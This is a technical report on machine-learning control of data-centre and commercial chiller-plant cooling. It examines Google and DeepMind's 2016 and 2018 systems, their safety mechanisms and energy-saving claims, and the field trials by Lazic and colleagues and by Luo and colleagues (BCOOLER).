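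In May 2026, overheating after a cooling failure disrupted an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in northern Virginia. In a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*, AWS referred to a loss of power during a "thermal event" and did not mention the control system. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was among the services that went offline, according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline*.

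Control equipment played a part in the Dutch outage of July 2026, but the cause was electrical, and construction work had made the redundant cooling unavailable. An AWS outage in Tokyo in 2019 is closer to what a faulty learned controller might do. According to The Stack, a bug in another company's cooling control software caused excessive communication between the control system and the cooling equipment, which eventually knocked the control system offline. The equipment was supposed to switch to maximum cooling if that happened, but a series of smaller problems added up to a severe outage. The Stack does not describe the software as a learned controller, but an operator who relies on a fallback to make a learned controller safe needs to know that the fallback will work.

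## Google's cooling system from recommendations to direct control, 2014 to 2018

Google used neural networks to advise its staff on cooling for about four years before it let a learned system run the equipment.

### Gao's model of efficiency

Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data centre team, built the first network in his "20 percent" time, which Google employees could spend on projects outside their normal jobs. Kava (2014) announced it that May in *Better data centers through machine learning*. The network predicted a data centre's PUE but did not control anything. Its 19 inputs included the server load, the weather, several setpoints and the number of chillers and cooling towers running.

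Gao's *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* describes a fairly small network with five hidden layers of 50 nodes each. Gao trained it on 70% of 184,435 readings, taken every five minutes over about two years of operation, and kept the rest for validation and testing. On the test data, its PUE predictions were off by an average of 0.004, or about 0.4% for a PUE of 1.1. Kava reported this as 99.6% accuracy.

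The percentage error makes the model look more accurate than it was. PUE cannot fall below 1, so a PUE of 1.1 can improve by at most 0.1, and an error of 0.004 is 4% of that. Gao also shuffled the readings before splitting them into training and test sets, to avoid favouring older or newer data. Many test readings therefore came only minutes before or after a training reading, in almost identical conditions, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would have performed in an unusually hot summer.

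Engineers used the model to test changes before making them. It predicted that raising the setpoints for the tower water and chilled water by 3 °F (1.7 °C) would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google ran a site that way for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half at the lower temperatures, using only periods with similar server load and wet-bulb temperature. When the towers did all the cooling, PUE was about 0.005 lower, as predicted. When the chillers were also running, PUE did not improve in this way, because the chillers started only after the towers had reached their maximum. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to energy actually saved, though Gao's test is a partial exception.

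The model did not predict temperature, so a setting that undercooled the servers could have looked efficient. Gao left it to analysts and operators to judge the predictions, so they had to catch such mistakes. Gao also warned that the model could be less accurate in conditions with less data. Its errors were already larger at PUEs above 1.14, which were rare in the records.

### The 2016 recommendations

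DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then worked with the data centre team on a system that recommended settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three ensembles, or groups of neural networks, trained on records from thousands of sensors. One ensemble predicted average future PUE. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would not break operating limits. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

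The team tested the system at one working data centre. A graph of a "typical day" shows PUE dropping sharply when the team switched the recommendations on and rising again when it switched them off. Comparing hours of the same day rules out gradual changes in equipment as the explanation, but weather and server load can change between morning and afternoon. Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in "PUE overhead". They write "up to" 40% in one passage but describe the cut as consistent in another, and do not explain how they calculated the baseline.

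The 40% and 15% figures can both be true because the first measures cooling energy and the second measures PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, which includes electrical losses as well as cooling. If only cooling changed, a 40% cut in cooling energy would reduce overhead by 15% when cooling makes up 37.5% of the overhead. The table applies this to a hypothetical site with a PUE of 1.12, which the trade magazine Electronics Cooling gives as Google's average for 2016.

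| Energy use | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100.0 | 100.0 | none |
| Cooling | 4.5 | 2.7 | −40% |
| Other overhead | 7.5 | 7.5 | none |
| All overhead | 12.0 | 10.2 | −15% |
| Whole site | 112.0 | 110.2 | −1.6% |

Journalists have often misreported the 15% figure. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) gives it as a cut in overall energy use, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) as an improvement in overall PUE. A 15% cut in a PUE of 1.12 would bring it to 0.95, which is impossible. A 40% cut in cooling energy would save 15% of a site's total energy only if cooling used 37.5% of that total, which would mean a PUE of at least 1.6. Google's average PUE was already down to 1.21 in 2008, according to Gao.

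Data Centre Magazine also says Google began deploying the system across its worldwide fleet in 2016, but Evans and Gao report a test at one site and a plan to expand. Electronics Cooling wrote in August 2018 that Google's average PUE was still about 1.12. A 15% cut in overhead across the fleet would have lowered that average to about 1.10, unless something else had raised it.

According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, although such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can save. Evans and Gao promised to publish an explanation of their method. Two years later, Electronics Cooling noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

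### Direct control in 2018

Operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, which saves power in the same way as balancing fan speeds. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without manual work.

On 17 August 2018, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that a new version was directly controlling cooling in multiple Google data centres. Google's copy of the announcement, by Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), adds an author but no technical detail. The system repeated the same cycle every five minutes:

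1. It collected a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors and sent it to Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks there predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy efficiency and temperature.
3. The system chose the actions that it predicted would use the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints.
4. It sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

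Gamble and Gao write that there were billions of possible actions. Ten settings with ten possible values each would produce ten billion combinations. Gamble and Gao do not list the settings or explain how the system searched through the possible actions.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most in a single line each, and do not discuss their weaknesses. The weaknesses below are inferences from how such mechanisms generally work.

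*Uncertainty estimation* removes actions whose effects the system cannot predict with confidence. Gamble and Gao do not explain how the system measured confidence. If it used disagreement among networks, as Luo and colleagues later did, it would reject a setting for which the predictions ranged from 23 to 31 °C, even if their average looked safe. This method would miss a mistake that all the networks shared. Uncertainty estimation may also reject unfamiliar settings that are safe and efficient.

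*Two-layer verification* guards against forbidden commands. The cloud system checks its choice against limits that the operators have defined, and the local system checks it again. The local system could therefore still reject a forbidden setting produced by a software error in the cloud. But a dangerous command can pass both checks if neither set of limits rules it out. For example, warm water, slow pumps and slow fans might each be acceptable alone but provide too little cooling together. Catching that would require limits on combinations of settings, or checks that predict temperatures.

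*Constant communication* between the cloud and the plant guards against lost connections, which could leave the equipment following old settings while the weather and server load changed. A working connection can still carry false sensor readings, and excessive communication disabled the control system in the Tokyo outage of 2019.

*Continuous monitoring* checks for violations of the safety constraints while the learned system is in control. It can detect a problem that the earlier checks missed if the sensors measure it, but this helps only if there is time to respond. If all cooling stopped in the small hall with 8 tonnes of metal, an alarm set 2 °C below the limit would give less than 90 seconds of warning.

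*Automatic failover* moves the plant to a "neutral state" after a violation, without waiting for a person. Gamble and Gao do not define that state. Removing the learned system can undo a bad setting but does not repair a broken chiller or remove heat that has already built up.

*Smooth transfer* prevents sudden changes during a failover. If the learned system was supplying water at 10 °C and the rules required 7 °C, an abrupt switch might start several machines at once or disturb the flow through a running chiller. But a gradual change delays the extra cooling. At half a degree per minute, the 3 °C change would take six minutes.

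*Rules and heuristics as backup* give the plant a familiar controller to return to when the learned system is off. The rules can also fail, and when they take over, the hall may already be warmer than it would have been under their control.

*Human override* lets operators leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence. A person may recognise a danger that no programmer anticipated, but has to notice it first. The system made 288 decisions a day, and operators had wanted it to control the cooling directly partly because supervising its recommendations took too much work, so they were unlikely to examine every decision.

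Several of these protections could fail together. A temperature sensor stuck at 24 °C could give the neural networks, the monitoring and the operators the same wrong reading, and the automatic failover would never start. Gamble and Gao do not report how often any of the protections intervened, which would be the most useful evidence of how well they worked.

### The narrow operating range

Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this put safety and reliability ahead of some energy savings, but they do not give the range or estimate the savings lost.

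Suppose a plant could safely supply water at 13 °C on a mild day, but the controller may not go above 10 °C. If each extra degree would cut chiller energy by 3%, the limit forgoes a saving of about 9%. It also keeps the controller closer to conditions it has data on, and a wrong choice is likely to do less harm. Normal settings can still provide too little cooling after a chiller fails or during a record heatwave. The limit also prevents the system from gathering data outside the permitted range, so its predictions there remain weak. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the limits as the technology matured.

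Making the water colder, rather than warmer, sometimes saved energy. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data centre operator, said the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data centre. In winter, cooling towers can make such water with little energy.

### From 12% to about 30%

According to Gamble and Gao, cooling efficiency in kW per ton was 12% better than a historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30% better nine months later. At a plant that had used 0.7 kW per ton, a 30% improvement would lower this to 0.49, reducing the power needed to remove 1,000 kW of heat from about 200 kW to 140 kW.

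Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to additional data. Their graph shows the number of training examples growing from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. But they label the performance curve "Trailing twelve-month AI performance" and do not explain how they treated months before direct control began. This matters because a twelve-month average can rise even when the controller is not improving.

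Suppose efficiency was already 12% better than the baseline in the year before launch, and direct control made it 36% better from the first day. After nine months, the average would cover three months at 12% and nine at 36%:

$$\frac{3 \times 12 + 9 \times 36}{12} = 30$$

The curve would rise from 12% to 30% without the controller having learned anything since its launch. If the average instead covered only months under direct control, the most recent months must have had savings above 30% to offset the lower earlier ones. The graph does not show which account is more accurate.

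The historical baseline is also a problem because milder weather, new equipment or better maintenance could have lowered the power used per ton. Operators had learned from the earlier recommendations, so the plant might have become more efficient even under manual control. The later trials in commercial buildings alternated between learned and rule-based control to make the comparison fairer.

The 30% figure does not show that direct control saved less than the 40% reported in 2016, because the two figures use different measures and baselines, and the narrow operating range may have reduced the later savings. Gamble and Gao published no server temperatures, so their results do not show how close the system came to its limits.

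### What the announcement says about danger

Gamble and Gao call it "mission-critical" for Google's data centres to run reliably and efficiently. They describe the safeguards and write that the system was operating "safely and dependably". They report no overheating incident and do not use the word "overheat" in the announcement.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite the announcement for the claim that unreliable policies can overheat devices and deny critical services. The claim is reasonable, since the outages in London and near Chicago show that losing cooling can interrupt important services. But the announcement is evidence of Google's precautions and does not document any harm from a learned policy. The lack of a reported incident is not strong evidence of safety either.

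### Whether it was reinforcement learning

Neither the 2016 nor the 2018 DeepMind announcement uses the term "reinforcement learning". Electronics Cooling applied the term to the system in August 2018 without citing a Google source, and Data Centre Magazine still used it in 2026. TWIML AI's earlier *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage* relays a Bloomberg article about presentations by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. He reportedly suggested that the 2016 system used something like deep Q-networks, the reinforcement learning method DeepMind had used to train programs to play Atari games. This account is too indirect to establish whether the system used reinforcement learning.

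Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count Google's data centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, and would want a public primary source showing that the system was more than predictive control. The survey is not entirely consistent, because the same section refers to "earlier reinforcement learning" for cooling Google's data centres.

The strongest evidence that Google's system used reinforcement learning comes from Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google. They describe their core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. They say their own system differed in controlling several chillers, which meant more actions and constraints, and in serving a commercial building, where demand for cooling changes more often. Neither difference suggests that the Google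 system used another kind of learning, although "similar" leaves some doubt.

A DeepMind patent, *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2020), is consistent with their account and lists Gao among the inventors. Its first claim, as reproduced in RPX's *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks*, covers an ensemble of models that scores a possible combination of settings by its predicted efficiency, given the data centre's current state.

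Either a predictive controller or a reinforcement learning controller could use such a score. A predictive controller can use a model that forecasts the effects of different settings, without learning a policy from the results of its own decisions. In reinforcement learning, the score usually estimates the total reward that follows an action, and the policy improves as new results change those estimates. The Google system accumulated training data while it was in control, which suggests that it learned partly from its own decisions. This and the statement by Luo and colleagues make reinforcement learning the more likely description, but the announcements do not describe the training in enough detail to confirm it. The risk of overheating depends little on which kind of controller it was, because either kind can choose a dangerous action if it predicts temperatures wrongly.

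### Google's statements in 2025 and 2026

More recent Google documents do little to clarify what happened to the system. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, but does not mention learned cooling control. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) discusses Google's data centre efficiency and its choice of cooling methods, but does not mention learned control either. Google may still be using the system despite these omissions. The fall in average PUE since 2018, from about 1.12 to 1.09, does not settle the question, because Google has also built new data centres and changed its equipment in that time.

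## Learning on a working cooling plant within fixed limits

Google's 2018 announcement lists safeguards but gives few measurements. Two papers by Google and DeepMind researchers report more. Lazic and colleagues let a controller experiment on a Google server floor for three hours, then had it run the cooling. Luo and colleagues tested a controller called BCOOLER for three months at each of two commercial sites, neither of them a data centre. Both teams relied on fixed limits on the controller's commands. Both also found that plentiful records from the existing controllers were less useful for training a learned controller than a much smaller amount of data from experiments.

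### A linear model of the server floor

The controller that Lazic and colleagues built set the fan speed and water valve of every air handling unit on the floor. It had no control over the temperature of the water that reached those units. To predict the effect of a setting, it used a linear model, which multiplies recent readings and commands by fixed weights and adds them up:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u_{t-k} + C\,d_{t-1}$$

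Here *x* stands for the sensor readings: cold-aisle temperatures, pressure differences, and the temperature of the air entering and leaving each unit. The fan and valve commands are *u*, and *d* is the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, neither of which the controller can set. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses the last two and a half minutes of data. Learning means finding the weights in *A*, *B* and *C*. *B* matters most for control because it holds the effects of the commands.

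Without further assumptions, the model would have far too many weights to learn in a few hours. A floor with 50 units, four readings per unit and two commands per unit would need about 300,000 weights for *A* and *B* alone, and three hours of data contain only 360 time steps. Lazic and colleagues reduced the number of weights in two ways. They assumed that each reading depends only on nearby equipment, so a cold-aisle temperature, for instance, depends on at most the six closest units. They also used the same weights wherever the floor's layout repeats, so each time step supplies many examples for the same small set of weights.

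Airflow and heat exchange are nonlinear, but the linear model only had to be accurate near normal operating conditions, and Lazic and colleagues found that it was good enough there.

### Random exploration within a safe range

At the start, the model predicted that nothing would ever change. To teach it, the controller moved every fan and valve at random, in small steps:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\bigl(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t + v_t)\bigr)$$

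The random step *v* is equally likely to take any value between −Δ and Δ, where Δ is the largest change allowed in 30 seconds. The maximum and minimum in the formula keep the command within a permitted range.

Suppose a fan may run between 40% and 80% of full speed and may change by up to 5 percentage points per step. If it is at 78% and the random step is +4, the controller sets it to 80% instead of 82%. With steps of this size, an unrestricted random walk would typically drift about 32 points in an hour, so within three hours the fan would probably cover most of its 40-point range. Small steps protect the hardware from the wear that large changes can cause.

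Lazic and colleagues chose the safe range from records of past operation. Where no records exist, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

Each fan and valve followed its own random walk. This helps the learning because if all the fans sped up together, the model couldn't separate their effects on a given rack. It probably helps safety too, since a unit that is cooling too little usually has neighbours that are cooling more. If six nearby units each independently spent a quarter of the time in the lowest quarter of their range, all six would be there together about 1/4,000 of the time.

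But limiting each unit separately does not rule out bad combinations. A peer reviewer asked Lazic and colleagues whether they only limited step size during exploration or also monitored temperatures at critical points. The published paper describes the limits on range and step size but gives no temperature at which exploration would stop.

### Choosing settings every 30 seconds

After exploration, the controller switched to model-predictive control: it planned a series of future commands, carried out only the first one, and planned again 30 seconds later with new readings. Each plan minimised a cost, summed over all the units and all the future steps:

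$$\sum_{s} q_s\,(x_s - x_s^{\text{target}})^2 + \sum_{c} r_c\,(u_c - u_c^{\min})^2$$

The left-hand sum penalises temperatures and pressures that differ from their targets. The right-hand sum penalises fan speeds and valve openings above their minimum, as a proxy for the cost of power and water. The weights *q* and *r* set the balance between the two. A plan contained about 1,200 commands. The calculation assumed that the server load and water temperature would stay constant. Frequent replanning limits the harm when that assumption or the model is wrong.

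This calculation sets hard limits only on the range of the commands and how much they can change per step. Temperature appears only as a penalty. Because cooling above the minimum is also penalised, the plan with the lowest total penalty will tend to leave the air slightly warmer than its target. An operator therefore needs to set the target some way below the temperature that the servers must not exceed.

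The controller kept updating its model while it ran, but only when a prediction missed by more than twice the usual error. Steady operation produces many nearly identical readings, and learning from all of them could have spoiled what the model had learned from exploring. Lazic and colleagues note that rare conditions or gradual changes in the equipment might require new rounds of exploration, which they did not study.

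### Three hours of exploration against a week of logs

To find out whether the exploration was necessary, Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each version control the floor for about a day:

- three hours of random exploration
- a week of records from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data
- three hours in which a learning controller always chose the action that looked best at the time, with no deliberate exploration

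The table shows the average cost of fan power and water under each version, in the units of the formula above. It includes only readings taken when temperature and pressure were very close to their targets, so that no version gains from cooling too little.

| Entering water | Server load (share of maximum) | Exploration | PID logs | Best-looking actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C or below | 70% or below | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
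| Above 20.5 °C | 70% or below | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| 20.5 °C or below | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All conditions | | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The exploration version had the lowest cost in all four conditions and was 6.5% cheaper overall than the PID-log version. It kept temperatures and pressures close to target in 85.8% of readings, compared with 77.2% for the PID-log version. Its cost advantage was smallest, about 3%, when the servers were busy and the water was warm. Each test lasted only a day, and the three tests took place on different days, but the three versions ranked in the same order in every condition.

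The controller in the right-hand column learned as it ran, and its data covered a wider range of commands than the PID logs, yet the model it produced was the most expensive of all. A controller that always takes the action it predicts is best doesn't test the alternatives that would expose its mistakes, so it can get stuck with a wrong model. To produce useful data, a learning program therefore has to take some actions other than the ones it predicts are best.

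### The comparison with PID control

Lazic and colleagues then compared the controller that had learned from exploration with the PID controllers it was meant to replace. To make the comparison fair, they gave it the same temperature target as the PID controllers, a fixed difference between the air leaving each unit and the water entering it. The learned controller ran for one day, and the PID figures cover a week.

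| Entering water | Server load (share of maximum) | PID controllers | Learned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C or below | 70% or below | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5 °C | 70% or below | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| 20.5 °C or below | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All conditions | | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

The learned controller was much cheaper than the PID controllers when the servers were busy, but more expensive when load was low and the water was cool. Differences in conditions between the two periods do not explain the overall result, since giving the four rows equal weight still yields a cost reduction of about 16%.

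The saving was smaller in dollars, with the learned controller costing 6% less than PID control. Another version, which regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly, cost 9.3% less. Lazic and colleagues call their cost formula a reasonable approximation, but note that the true dollar cost does not follow its squared terms and may change over time.

They estimate from that last figure that the approach could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs. They attribute the saving to adjusting all the units jointly and running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, so some of it may come from warmer air rather than better decisions. The 9% is also a share of only the power and water that the air handling units use, so the saving as a share of the whole site's energy would be smaller.

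The comparison also leaves out about a quarter of the readings, those furthest from the targets. Excluding them is sensible for comparing costs, but they are the most useful readings for assessing overheating. The PID controllers held the air temperature closer to its target than the learned controller did.

The test was also far shorter than specialists now recommend. Khabbazi and Pergantis (2025) advise testing a controller for at least seven days, and ideally for a month or more, in their review of heating and cooling trials, *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. Even a month can leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana and measured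 a saving of 20.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. Conditions on a server floor are steadier than in a house, but a single day of testing provides no good way to calculate such an interval. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

### How BCOOLER chose its actions

BCOOLER worked on chiller plants. One of them served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo and colleagues describe the controller's method in much more detail than Google did for the similar 2018 system. Every five minutes BCOOLER went through these steps:

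1. It generated candidate actions, each a full set of 12 commands. Even with only four values for each continuous setting there would be about 10 million combinations. By applying the limits on commands as it built up each combination, the program reduced these to about 100,000. Most were small changes from the current settings, with a few larger ones.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of every candidate over the next 15 minutes: the plant's average energy use, and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach.
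3. The controller removed every candidate that it predicted would break a limit on a measurement. To be cautious, it added the networks' disagreement to their average prediction before comparing it with the limit.
4. In 95% of decisions it chose the remaining candidate with the best energy score, counting disagreement as a penalty. In the other 5% it explored, counting disagreement as a bonus.
5. It sent the result to the building's own control system, which ran further safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment.

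With ten networks and 100,000 candidates, a single decision could take a million network calculations, and the controller had about a minute to finish them.

In this invented example of the uncertainty penalty, the chilled water must not exceed 7.2 °C and there are four candidates. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across the networks' predictions.

| Candidate | Highest water temperature | Power | Power plus disagreement | Power minus disagreement |
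|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 ± 0.2 °C | 210 ± 3 kW | 213 | 207 |
| B | 6.9 ± 0.1 °C | 200 ± 15 kW | 215 | 185 |
| C | 7.0 ± 0.4 °C | 190 ± 4 kW | removed | removed |
| D | 6.8 ± 0.3 °C | 205 ± 4 kW | 209 | 201 |

Candidate C has the lowest predicted power, and its average predicted temperature of 7.0 °C is below the limit. But adding 0.4 °C brings it to 7.4 °C, which is above the limit, so the controller removes C. In an ordinary decision, it then chooses D, because B's average predicted power is lower but the networks' predictions for B differ too much. In an exploratory decision, B becomes the most likely choice, because trying it would give the controller new information and might reveal a large power saving.

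A margin of one standard deviation is fairly thin. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve and the disagreement measured their spread correctly, a candidate exactly at the edge of the margin would still break the limit about 16% of the time. Candidates near the edge are often attractive because warmer water usually takes less energy to produce.

The daily retraining changed the controller's choices, and those choices produced new data. This cycle is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

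### Limits that can and cannot be guaranteed

BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measured results. At one site, for example, it could set each chiller's temperature only between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 and 11.1 °C), and had to run between one and three cooling towers. Luo and colleagues required the controller to obey the action constraints without exception, but these constraints limit only the commands it sends. A chiller set to 45 °F may still produce warmer water if it is overloaded.

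The team could not guarantee that the 24 constraints on measurements would be met, partly because the measurements depend on weather and demand that no one can predict exactly. The facility managers tolerated small violations. In principle, the team could have turned each limit into a penalty in the reward, but they found it very hard to get managers to say how large the penalty for a given violation should be.

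Writing down the limits was itself difficult. A manager could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some limits were also complicated. For example, the maximum permitted value of one temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

Constraints could also conflict, and in some decisions BCOOLER's filters removed every candidate action. Luo and colleagues don't describe the particular conflicts, but one could arise if a chiller's setpoint were 42 °F, one constraint allowed it to change by at most 1 °F at a time, and another required it to be at least 44 °F in the present operating mode. The team traced such cases to the constraints responsible and worked with Trane to correct them. They also regularly compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the rule-based controller. Several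 times they found that the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, and they relaxed those constraints.

### Returning control to the rules

The rule-based controller ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. After that, control returned to the rules automatically if a constraint was violated by more than the tolerable amount, or if BCOOLER produced no action because of a software error or conflicting constraints. Trane and the researchers could also switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

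The automatic handover starts only after a sensor has measured a violation, so it can't prevent the violation itself. That is acceptable in a shopping centre, where being slightly too warm for fifteen minutes bothers people but doesn't harm equipment. In a densely packed server hall, the same delay could use up most of the available margin.

The other trigger has a weakness in hot weather. When the plant is near full capacity, the networks may predict that every candidate breaks some limit. The controller would then hand over to the rules when there is little spare cooling, and the rules can't create more. This is an inference from the design, and Luo and colleagues report no such case. They mention that handovers happened and that some led the team to faulty sensor data, but they don't say how many handovers there were.

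### Alternating days and the measured savings

The trials compared BCOOLER with Trane's rules by giving each of them control on alternate days. This meant that both faced similar weather and, because a week has an odd number of days, that each ran on both busy Mondays and quiet Sundays. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant. For instance, if BCOOLER had let the water warm up in the evening to save energy, Trane's rules would have used extra energy to cool it again the next morning.

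Alternating days does not remove every difference in conditions, so the analysis also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Suppose a plant under the rules uses 300 kW in mild hours and 600 kW in hot ones, and a learned controller uses 270 kW and 570 kW. The learned controller saves 10% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones. If 70% of its hours were mild but only 50% of the rules' hours were, comparing overall averages would give 360 kW for the learned controller and 450 kW for the rules, a saving of 20%. Averaging the mild-hour and hot-hour savings, weighted by the time the two controllers together spent in each, gives 8%.

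With this method, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use complex, matching the order in which Luo and colleagues describe the sites. The percentages cover only the chiller plant's energy, so the saving for a whole building would be smaller.

This is considerably stronger evidence than a single day on a server floor. The baseline was also demanding, because Trane had tuned the rules while preparing the sites for the trials. Luo and colleagues expect higher savings against an average plant. However, they publish no confidence intervals, and both trials took place in a season of changing weather, without a full summer or winter. Savings grew as one of the trials went on. The controller could have been learning, but the team was also fixing its software, and the cooler autumn weather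 gave the controller more room to optimise. The trial cannot separate these explanations. Rawat's survey describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

BCOOLER did best when load was low and the weather cool, whereas the controller on Google's server floor did worst when load was low and the water cool. These results are compatible because the two controlled different machines, but they are a reason not to assume that a learned controller has the advantage under the same conditions everywhere.

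Both controllers broke some of the limits. BCOOLER satisfied the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as the rules did. Some constraints proved too tight for either controller to meet, and the team revised them. The violations by the rules are therefore partly a sign of badly chosen limits, since no one had written those limits down when the rules were designed. Luo and colleagues report how often each constraint held, averaged over a trial. This average does not show how large the worst violation was, which a server operator would most want to know.

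### Why logs from a fixed controller teach so little

Both teams already had records from established, safe controllers. These records are difficult to learn from because a controller that works well keeps temperatures steady, which makes the effects of its actions hard to see in the data.

The PID loops on Google's data centre floor kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. In an invented example, each extra 10 points of server load warms a unit's air by 2 °C, each extra 10 points of valve opening cools it by 1 °C, and the PID loop keeps the air 4 °C warmer than the water.

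| Entering water | Server load | Valve opening | Leaving air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 °C | 40% | 40% | 24.0 °C |
| 20.5 °C | 50% | 60% | 24.5 °C |
| 21.0 °C | 60% | 80% | 25.0 °C |

A model fitted to these records can match them perfectly with the formula "the air is 4 °C warmer than the water", which leaves out the valve. Suppose a learned controller uses this model to look for savings under the conditions in the middle row. The model predicts that the air would stay at 24.5 °C if the valve were closed from 60% to 40%, so closing it appears to offer a saving without warming the air. In fact the air would warm to 26.5 °C. A cruder model might do even worse and predict that opening the valve warms the air, because the air in the table is warmest when the valve is furthest open.

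More records of the same kind would not help because they would all fit the same formula. Random exploration, however, frequently moves the valve while the load stays the same, and even one row recording such a change would help a great deal.

Lazic and colleagues suspected that the model trained on PID logs had learned this kind of shortcut. Luo and colleagues found the same problem in the early version of their model that often ignored the commands. Ordinary accuracy measures did not reveal it, because the networks could predict the plant's behaviour under the rules well from the sensor readings alone. To detect the problem, Luo's team wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. One test raised or lowered a chiller's setpoint by 0.5 °F, with everything else unchanged, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by about the right amount. The combined score on these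 tests became the main factor in deciding whether to put a new model into service.

The team improved the score by giving each network only 50 of the 176 available readings, chosen so that the commands would affect its predictions. They accepted somewhat less accurate predictions in some cases so that the model would better capture cause and effect. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although those pumps use a lot of power. So the team trained BCOOLER only on data from periods when it was in control, and discarded roughly ten times as much data from rule-based control.

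The older records covered most of a year, so discarding them also removed any information they held about seasons in which BCOOLER had not yet run. Luo and colleagues did not have time to test the effect of each change separately, and they present their explanation for discarding the records as a hypothesis.

Later experiments in simulated buildings support it. In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a year of ordinary thermostat-style control and another on a year in which the heating repeatedly swept between its minimum and maximum. The first model correctly predicted whether a given heating level would make the room warmer or cooler over the next 15 minutes 76% of the time, and the second 96%. A model trained on several conventionally controlled buildings was right only 54% of the time, so a wider variety of such records did not solve the problem.

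A model fitted to ordinary operating records can be worse than guessing. In *ThermoForce*, Wang (2026) fitted a simple physical model to records from simulated buildings and found that, in the hot climate of Phoenix, it predicted the direction of cooling's effect correctly only 1% of the time. A different model, which needed one to three days of deliberate changes to the controls, reached 95%. Wang also describes getting more from ordinary records by learning how a building behaves during the hours when its heating or cooling is off, but a data centre has few such hours, if any.

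Records from a fixed controller can still be useful. On Google's floor, the model trained on them ran the cooling for a day at a cost only 7% above that of the model trained on exploratory data. Its simplicity may have helped. In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) gave three weeks of records from a simulated heat pump to Chronos-2, a large forecasting model trained on many kinds of data. It predicted room temperature accurately under the existing controller, but its forecast did not change when they added 6 °C to the planned temperature of the heating water. A plain linear model captured a good part of the effect from the same records.

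Lazic and colleagues also used the old data to set their safe range for exploration. Luo and colleagues drew on it for many of the relationships in their tests and for the rules that chose how many chillers to run. The existing controller was more useful for setting limits and checking the learned model than as an example to learn from.

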